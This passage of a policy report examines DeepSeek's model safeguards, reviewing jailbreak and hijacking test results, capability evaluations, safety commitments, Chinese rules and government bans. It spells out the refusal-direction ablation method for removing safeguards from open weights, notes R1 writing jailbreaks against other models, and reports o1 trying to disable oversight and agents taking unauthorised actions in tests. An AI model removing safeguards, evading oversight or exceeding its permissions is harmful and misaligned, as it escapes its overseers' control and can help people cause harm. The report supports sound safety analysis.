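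Closed models don't always have good safeguards, though. GPT-4o did about as badly as the open models in two of these tests (86% in Cisco's and 84% in *MT-JailBench*), while GPT-5, also from OpenAI, did far better. OpenAI seems to have learned to build better safeguards with its later models, which reason before they answer and can consider whether to refuse.

Open models can have good safeguards. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested models with 96 jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 34.4% of the time against V3.1 and 39.6% against R1-0528, but only 2.1% against Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open model from Microsoft. The comparison is imperfect because Phi is small and much less capable, and a weak model may fail to produce a useful answer. But Phi also answered fewer of 120 harmful requests made without a jailbreak, 7.5% compared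 with 28.3% for V3.1.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, is a better comparison. CAISI found in July 2026 that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most malicious hacking requests even when testers used a public jailbreak. It was probably harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other Chinese open models CAISI compared it with, including DeepSeek's V4. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. It also never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose.

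Neither being a Chinese company nor releasing its models openly forced DeepSeek to have weak safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1 that, by their account, blocks nearly all common threats. DeepSeek and Meta could both have done more with the methods available to them.

DeepSeek looks worse than other open developers in tests of hijacking. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether text planted in a model's input could override its instructions. This worked 40% of the time against R1, 34% against V3, 25% against Llama 3.3 and 16% against o3-mini. The difference between R1 and Llama is moderate, but it is in the same direction as CAISI's result.

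### Did learning to reason make R1 less safe?

The studies disagree about whether R1 is less safe than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe and attributes its harmful answers to a lack of extensive safety training. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 was worse than V3 at refusing to help with computer crime but did better across a wide range of prohibited subjects and against jailbreaks. In the Beijing academy's tests, jailbreaks worked 66.7% of the time on an updated V3, well above the rate for R1-0528.

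Reasoning probably both helps and harms safety. Zhou and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found that R1 usually refused a request when its reasoning had identified a danger. Sometimes it complied anyway, or wrote out harmful details in its reasoning before refusing. A user who can read the reasoning gets those details even when R1 refuses. In the test of a code-running tool, the researchers judged R1's reasoning safe in 39% of cases and its final answers safe in 50%.

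Reasoning also made the unsafe answers more useful. In the phishing test, R1 scored 3.8 out of 5 for persuasion, while V3 scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 scored 2.1. (Llama itself did the grading, so the exact scores deserve some caution.)

### Tests by people with no reason to attack DeepSeek

Cisco sells security products, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to dominate. There would be good reason to doubt their finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak if no one else had found the same.

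But Chinese researchers found problems too. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), from the state-owned telephone company China Unicom, tested R1 and V3 in Chinese and concluded that both had significant safety deficiencies. A state-owned company has no obvious interest in embarrassing an admired Chinese AI developer. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, 86% of R1's answers under attack were unsafe.

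Chinese tests don't always measure what an American reader means by safety. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. The standard covers 31 kinds of risk in five categories. These include politically unacceptable content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a model could do well on most of the 31 and still explain how to attack a water supply.

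The results also vary a lot by subject. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tested requests for malicious software, of which o1 refused 70% and R1 refused 54%. That difference is real but much smaller than the one between 94% and 8%.

### How much danger the weak safeguards added

Refusal tests measure whether a model answers harmful requests, but not whether its answers are useful. A model that gives useless bomb-making instructions fails such a test without endangering anyone. Weak safeguards add real danger only if the model can provide harmful information that the user can act on and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

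Amodei drew this distinction in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". But he didn't think models at the time were "literally dangerous" in this way, though he said they might be later that year or the next. He gave no figures. His playing down of the immediate danger carries some weight because he was arguing for tighter chip controls in the same interview and had a reason to stress the danger.

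R1 was strong in biology. In April 2025 researchers from several groups, including the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. eWeek reported that R1 scored 38.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 43.8% and just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.6%. Both of those models came out after R1, so R1 may have been about the best model in the world at this test when DeepSeek released it, and by Amodei's account it would answer anything.

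That is the most worrying result about any of the 2025 models. But answering written questions is very different from growing a virus. The experts who scored 22% can do laboratory work that a beginner with a chatbot can't, and the study didn't test anyone in a laboratory. The questions also left out explicitly hazardous material.

R1 was unremarkable in tests of other dangers. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including hacking, AI research and copying themselves to other computers. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes, which was about the level of the best models of September 2024. METR deliberately makes its tasks easier than real cybercrime or self-replication, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage either. METR found no strong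 evidence that R1 could do such work better than an expert who spent more than half an hour on it. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had also found nothing in V3 beyond what existing models could do.

In June METR used a revised set of tasks and put R1 at 27 minutes and R1-0528 at 31, against 92 for o3. The uncertainty is large (13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528). METR spent only about a day preparing each model for the June tests, and in March it had thought that further training could make R1 significantly better as an agent. Because R1's weights are open, other people could attempt that training.

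The smaller dangers were real. R1 readily wrote fairly persuasive phishing messages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so weak safeguards on one model can undermine those on others. Still, a criminal in January 2025 could have jailbroken GPT-4o almost as easily, so R1's weak safeguards added to the danger only where R1 could do things that GPT-4o and Llama could not.

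By 2026, DeepSeek's models gave more cause for concern. V4 Pro scored 52% on the text-only questions of the virology test, where experts score 21.1%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). V4 Pro also solved 32% of CAISI's hardest hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested V4 Pro on 70 narrower hacking tasks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In internal tests in 2025, AISI had found larger gaps between open and closed models.

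Together, AISI's comparison and FAR.AI's results give a rough measure of how much V4 Pro's weak safeguards harm everyone else. Anthropic's safeguards could keep Opus 4.5's hacking ability from a low-skilled attacker for only about five months. After that, the attacker could get similar ability from DeepSeek with 15 minutes of work.

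## Whether DeepSeek acts less carefully than its Western rivals

An easily jailbroken model is one sign of a careless developer. A careful developer also tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publishes the results, and decides in advance which results would make it stop. DeepSeek did very little of this publicly in 2025. Some Western companies did no more, and those that did the most have since loosened their rules.

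### What DeepSeek published about R1's safety

The paper that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025 contained almost nothing on safety. DeepSeek described a late stage of training that rewarded harmless answers, but gave no results from safety tests. It measured only one effect of this training, a loss of accuracy on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% if safety training hadn't taught it to refuse some of the questions.

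OpenAI had disclosed much more about o1. It rated o1's risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium". In tests, o1 tried to switch off a mechanism for overseeing it 5% of the time, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. That result reflects badly on OpenAI's own model, so publishing it is decent evidence that the company was really looking for problems.

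DeepSeek did better eight months later, in September 2025, when *Nature* published a version of *DeepSeek-R1* with a long appendix on safety. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, which is to DeepSeek's credit, though *Scientific American* reported that the company added safety details in response to the reviewers' comments. DeepSeek must have done some of the safety work after releasing R1, because it compared the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

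The appendix describes a filter on DeepSeek's own chatbot. The service compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the conversation to V3 along with 11 safety standards, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw R1's answer. Most of the standards cover ordinary content moderation, such as insults, gambling tips and earthquake predictions. One forbids advice on crime, including hacking and making weapons or controlled biochemicals.

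To test R1 with and without the filter, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 subjects, in Chinese and English, which makes 1,120 in all. It then combined them with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a sample it agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
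| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 looks like the safest model in the table when the filter is on, but it is the worst on both tests without it, and anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that developers build a similar filter, which is sensible advice for a business, but a criminal has no reason to follow it. The filter may not protect DeepSeek's paid service either, since FAR.AI easily jailbroke V4 Pro there.

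DeepSeek also described the results somewhat generously, writing that R1 did exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers on that subject were unsafe, about twice Claude's 14.1%.

Without the filter, R1 also scored only 35% for safety on HarmBench, the list from which Cisco drew its 50 requests. DeepSeek blamed this on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright accounts for 100 of the list's 400 text requests. If DeepSeek used all 400, R1 failed on 260, and at least 160 of those failures were not about copyright. Copyright could explain a larger share of the failures when the grader sees only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. R1's score then rises to 58%, which would mean 168 failures, up to 100 of them about copyright.

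DeepSeek reported no tests of how much R1 could help someone make a biological weapon, or of whether it could copy itself to another computer. People who want to slow AI down worry most about these dangers.

### Tests that DeepSeek kept private

DeepSeek may have run tests for severe dangers without publishing them. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier risks", according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. DeepSeek did not comment, and nobody outside the company knows when it ran the tests or what it found. A version of the story on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, adds that the tests covered self-replication and hacking. These reports are weak evidence that some people at DeepSeek think about such dangers.

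Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance nonprofit in Singapore, gave a commercial explanation for the secrecy. She argued that American companies publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money, whereas in China a model with known risks has trouble winning over regulators and investors. If she is right, a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence of how careful it is than an American company's silence would be.

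Chinese researchers can publish this kind of work, however. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did so in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed models for seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It judged them against "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. According to Chang and Hsiao, the laboratory's research drew attention to the risk that models such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1-0528 might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. So there was no political ban on DeepSeek publishing such work. But Sun's explanation could still be right about companies because, unlike a state laboratory, they have customers they might frighten.

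A secret test can make a company more careful if the company acts on the results, but it won't reassure rivals. An American developer deciding whether it can risk slowing down has to rely on public evidence.

### Promises DeepSeek signed

In December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing a set of AI safety commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and to set up safety teams. Singer thought the text drew directly on commitments Western developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some of the wording is identical.

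The main difference is that the Chinese commitments leave out red lines. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to identify levels of danger they would not accept and to plan what to do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments do go further on data security, and they include a promise to take appropriate safety measures when releasing open models. Singer suggests that the red lines are missing because Beijing wanted to signal support for AI after its harsh treatment of technology companies a few years earlier, and red lines might have looked too restrictive.

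A few weeks after making this promise, DeepSeek released R1's weights without publishing any red-teaming results, and testers broke the model's safeguards in 50 out of 50 attempts. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise, because it might have done the red-teaming in private, and "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything.

Chinese institutions introduced a longer version in July 2025. Under the bilingual text, republished by the Chinese security website Secrss, companies are asked to red-team a model before every release or update and to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, treats DeepSeek's absence from this second round as a reason for doubt. The absence may mean little, because the July text was a new plan that companies had not yet signed, and DeepSeek had reportedly just disclosed how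 it was carrying out the first set of promises.

Signing a safety commitment is weak evidence of caution in the West too. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments but has since received a failing grade for safety, as DeepSeek has.

### An F for DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral

DeepSeek fell from a D to an F in the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven independent experts, including a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine leading AI companies for that edition.

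| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

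In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangers it tests for, what results would worry it and how it would respond. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. DeepSeek had not, and neither had Mistral, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Whether DeepSeek is less careful therefore depends on the rival. It is far less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, clearly less careful than Meta, and about as careful as xAI, which is based in California, and Mistral, which is French. If American developers can't slow down because careless companies are close behind, the American government could already regulate one of those companies, xAI.

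The index has a serious weakness as a measure of carefulness because the panel relied mostly on public information. The institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. Five companies also answered a survey about their practices, but DeepSeek did not, so its F partly reflects how little it disclosed. The grade is probably still about right, because outside tests of DeepSeek's models also found weak safeguards.

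Even the leaders did badly in some areas. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave no company better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and the best grade in July 2026 was a D+. No company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps real people do dangerous things. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time, and its leadership can overrule its safety advisers.

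Better testing doesn't mean better-behaved models, either. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, pointed out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in August 2026 by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during controlled hacking tests. The actions caused no known harm. The companies' precautions weren't enough to keep their agents within bounds, but the count can't show that they were less careful than DeepSeek, because stronger models have more ways to misbehave.

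### What China's rules require

In its recommendations to DeepSeek, the institute complains that leaving safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". This matters more because the Chinese government's binding rules are mostly about content and don't require companies to test for catastrophic dangers.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to subvert the state, promotes terrorism or discriminates. A public service that could sway opinion needs a security assessment, and its owner must register the algorithm. The measures contain nothing specific about biological weapons or about AI escaping human control, and they don't apply to research that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

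The technical standard that supports the measures is more exact. It requires a developer to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and to show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. The developer must also filter its training data and red-team the model. These steps protect ordinary users to some extent, but the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, thinks the political security of the regime comes first. Huawei's safer version of R1 shows the same priorities. Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025) describes it as designed to comply with Chinese regulations by blocking both politically sensitive and harmful content.

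These rules may explain why DeepSeek gave R1 an effective filter but weak built-in safeguards. Chinese officials care about the service the Chinese public uses, which includes the filter, and much less about what people abroad do with the downloaded weights.

Chinese officials take the larger dangers seriously, at least in official documents. In September 2025 the country's main AI standards body, which works with its internet regulator, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework kept the Communist Party's usual focus on controlling information but reflected growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. It also covers the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Chang and Hsiao, it includes a warning that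 AI might become self-aware and seek resources to copy itself.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is guidance, so DeepSeek breaks no law by ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence by updating the framework each year. A 2025 revision of China's cybersecurity law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

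| | Content | Catastrophic risks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Bans subversive, terrorist, discriminatory and other prohibited content | No specific requirements | Yes |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Recommends controls on harmful and politically unacceptable content | Recommends measures against weapons misuse, abuse of open models and loss of control | No |

Guidance sometimes becomes law in China. Singer notes that recommendations from the same industry alliance that drew up DeepSeek's 2024 commitments led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. There were signs of this in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a state-backed testing organisation added frontier dangers to its safety benchmark in February. Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September. Beijing still let DeepSeek publish the weights of V4, and Tech Policy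 Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials evidently didn't think the danger was unacceptable.

American law was no stricter when R1 came out. That same day, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

### Whether DeepSeek made Western developers less careful

Sam Altman gave the clearest sign that R1 hurried a Western company. On the day of the Nvidia crash, he posted that R1 was impressive, that OpenAI would obviously deliver much better models, and that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so that release was on schedule.

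In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, after previously giving them months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. DeepSeek was part of that pressure, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Meta and xAI, and nobody has shown that it would have tested for longer without R1.

The companies' written policies are easier to date. Several of them allow a developer to do less if its competitors are doing less.

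| Policy | What would let the developer do less | Whom the provision mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards | Another developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations don't adopt similar protections | Organisations across the field |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Another leading developer |
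| Anthropic, 2026 | Other relevant developers don't follow the full recommendations | Other relevant developers |

None of these provisions mentions DeepSeek or China. Anthropic wrote its 2024 exception three months before R1 came out, so it can't be a response to R1. Google DeepMind's provision is very unlikely to be one, since the company published it only two weeks after R1's release. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did, but the first version of its policy, in September 2023, already allowed it to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

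The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is the most plausible example of DeepSeek's influence. It came less than three months after R1, and a Chinese company releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards fits its description, but xAI or Meta would fit equally well. OpenAI also said that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

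The changes went further in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because of what competitors might do. One member of its panel judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warned that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

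According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. Each made it conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

### Is it reasonable to copy a careless rival?

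A respectable argument supports these exceptions. If a free model already gives an attacker all the help that OpenAI's model would, OpenAI's safeguards annoy its customers without protecting anyone, and the company can drop them without increasing the danger.

The free model is usually several months behind, so a developer that matched its rival's safeguards would give attackers the extra ability before the free model caught up. OpenAI seems to recognise this in its conditions.

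The exceptions could also apply far more often than their wording suggests. OpenAI's seems written for a rare emergency, but its condition will be met repeatedly if a Chinese developer reaches each new level of ability within about a year and publishes a model that anyone can jailbreak in 15 minutes. If every developer's promises depend on what the others do, the least careful one, Chinese or not, can release all the rest from theirs. The institute's panel called this an incentive for "a collective race to the bottom".

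Relaxing safeguards also weakens the case for staying ahead. Take the earlier example in which the rival's risk is 20%, a slowdown cuts the leader's risk by 4 points, and the threshold for slowing down is 29%. If the leader responds to the rival by cutting corners, and its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the threshold becomes

4 ÷ (20 − 15 + 4) ≈ 44%

so the leader should now accept a considerably greater chance of being overtaken. The argument for racing assumes that the world is safer with the careful developer in front, and each concession to competition makes that a little less true.

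## What publishing the weights changed, and what governments did about it

When DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, it gave up most of its control over how people would use the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can fix a newly discovered jailbreak for every customer at once, or withdraw the model. DeepSeek could only publish a better version and hope that people switched. Anyone who had downloaded R1 could keep the original, alter it and pass it on.

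Businesses will switch to a version that resists hijacking, but the users who pose the greatest risk, such as those who want help with a cyberattack, are the least likely to give up a version that provides it.

DeepSeek also lost sight of many of its users, because other people could now run the model.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompts | Who can add filters or cut off a user |
|---|---|---|
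| DeepSeek's app or paid service | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Another company's service | That company | That company |
| The user's own computers | Only the user | Nobody |

Running the full R1 takes at least five Nvidia H200 chips, because its weights fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and each chip holds 141. That is too much for most homes, but anyone can rent a server with eight. The smallest distilled model runs on a laptop, though it is much less capable.

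In October 2026 DeepSeek made its models easier for other companies to host by publishing DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own customers. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, expected hosting companies to adopt it quickly, which would lower the price of DeepSeek's models everywhere or raise the hosts' profits. A customer who worries about Chinese law can use one of these hosts without sending anything to DeepSeek.

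### How people remove safeguards

Someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can change the model itself. Arditi and colleagues described a simple method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers recorded these vectors while a model read harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

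*r* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They scaled *r* to length 1 and then removed it from every vector *x* that the model computed:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

The term *x* · *r* measures how far *x* points in the direction of *r*, so *x*′ has nothing left in that direction. The models then mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. An engineer can build the same change into the weights permanently, without further training. The method worked on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. R1 is far larger, but hobbyists soon published versions of its distilled models with refusals removed this way.

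Better safety training at DeepSeek would have stopped someone with a jailbreak copied from social media. That is worth doing, because most people who misuse a model will never edit its weights. But it would not have stopped a competent engineer from editing the weights to remove the safeguards, or anyone else from downloading the edited model. To keep a truly dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, an open-weight developer has to act before release, either by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by not publishing the model.

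People also modify R1 for good purposes. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics that the Chinese government censors. Huawei's safer version of R1 is another example, although Huawei strengthened the censorship.

### The case for open release

Much of the evidence about DeepSeek's safety exists because outside testers such as CAISI could run the models on their own computers. Researchers can also look inside an open model and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A small company can adapt the model to its own work, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to anyone.

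Defenders of open release also argue that R1 gave criminals little they could not already get from a jailbroken GPT-4o. They see danger in a few companies keeping all the capable models, because those companies and their governments would then decide who may use them. This worries people outside the United States in particular.

These are good reasons to release a model like R1, but they become less persuasive as models improve, because most of the benefits could wait a year while people study the risks, and nobody can undo a mistaken release. The comparison with existing models also has to use ones that people can actually misuse, because a closed model with equal ability and strong safeguards doesn't make an open one harmless.

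### Eleven times the downloads

NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The increase is partly so large because the count starts in the month R1 was released. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since an automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million customers.

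Other Chinese developers gained too. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of nearly 16% for American developers' models. According to researchers at Stanford University, Chinese models were the basis for 63% of the new derivatives (models made by adapting existing ones) on Hugging Face in September 2025. Alibaba probably contributed more to this than DeepSeek did, because its Qwen family includes many small models that are cheap to adapt.

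American companies build on Chinese models as well. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Brand and Lambert wrote in October that Nvidia had long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron family. Nobody has a good count of these companies, because a company that runs the weights itself doesn't need to tell anyone.

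DeepSeek's own app did less well. Millions of Americans downloaded it in 2025, but DeepSeek did not make the top ten in a recent survey of opinion about AI tools (Farrell 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). The app's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how widely people use the models.

### How long a leader's restraint lasts

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. DeepSeek's models trailed by longer, and another developer often had the best open model. Moonshot's K2.6, for example, came out in the same week of April as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and scored about two points higher on Epoch's index.

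The gap may be a little longer than four months. Epoch put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's usual pace, 8 points takes about seven months, so four to seven months is a safer estimate.

An American developer might release a model that could help with serious cyberattacks and protect it with excellent safeguards. On these figures, attackers can then expect a free model of similar ability, with safeguards they can remove, within about half a year. They may have to wait longer, because Chinese open models have tended to be further behind at hacking than at other tasks.

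The developer could also test the model privately for three months before releasing it. This would delay the free version by three months too if open developers learn from the leader's released models, but it would have no effect on them if they work independently. How much good an American developer does by waiting therefore depends on how much DeepSeek relies on American models.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 is the best example so far. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match the model within 9 to 11 months. If they do, and publish the weights as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, Anthropic will have delayed the spread of that level of ability by less than a year.

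A delay like that helps more against some dangers than others. Six months is long enough to patch a lot of software, especially with help from the leader's model. A few months would do little to prepare for an engineered virus, because governments would need vaccines, protective equipment and factories, which take much longer to put in place.

### Has anyone misused DeepSeek's models?

Public evidence that people have used DeepSeek's models to do serious harm is thin. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacker, apparently a Chinese speaker, had broken into several South Korean financial institutions and stolen data. According to IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the hacker combined language models with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses. The case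 is evidence that freely available AI tools help criminals, but IANS does not name the language models, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's were among them.

A lack of known cases is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor how customers use their services and publish reports on the misuse they find. Nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer, and the police may never learn which model wrote a piece of malicious software. DeepSeek's models could have helped with many small crimes without anyone finding out.

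A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, and nobody has traced one to DeepSeek. This is some evidence that releasing R1 did not do grave harm, which is unsurprising given R1's limited capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about V4 Pro, which has been out for only a few months and is considerably better at hacking and biology.

### What governments restricted

Governments acted quickly against DeepSeek in 2025, mostly because they worried about where users' data went. Few were trying to stop people from misusing its models.

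| Date | Government | Action | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | The privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. | Data protection |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | The digital ministry tells public agencies not to use DeepSeek. | Leaks of information to China |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | The government bans DeepSeek from its systems and devices. | Data collection and foreign access |
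| February 2025 | South Korea | The foreign, trade and defence ministries block DeepSeek on their computers. | Data collection and leaks |
| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | The governor bans DeepSeek from state devices and networks. | Chinese access to data, and security flaws |
| December 2025 | United States | Congress requires intelligence agencies to remove the DeepSeek application. | None given in the section |
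| 24 July 2026 | United States | The Department of Homeland Security orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. | Chinese access to data, and security flaws |

Italy's order went further than most because it was meant to protect the public as well as officials. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator also had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months. But Italians and South Koreans could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

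Farrell reports that New York banned DeepSeek from state devices over censorship as well as privacy. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against Chinese models in general, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Virginia's stated reasons for its ban came closest to the concern about dangerous misuse. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the governor cited studies which found that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaks and failed to block harmful prompts. A ban on government laptops is an odd remedy for that problem, because it doesn't stop people outside the government from misusing the model.

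In December 2025, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The requirement is in Section 6604 of the annual defence law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The standards also apply to contractors who run such systems, and they must include exceptions for research and national security. Congress defined the target narrowly, as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so a contractor who put V3's weights inside its own product could argue that the section doesn't cover that product.

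### An order that covers products built on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security closed that gap for ordinary civilian systems with an order that also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order excludes civilian agencies' national security systems, and Section 6604 covers such systems only at intelligence agencies.

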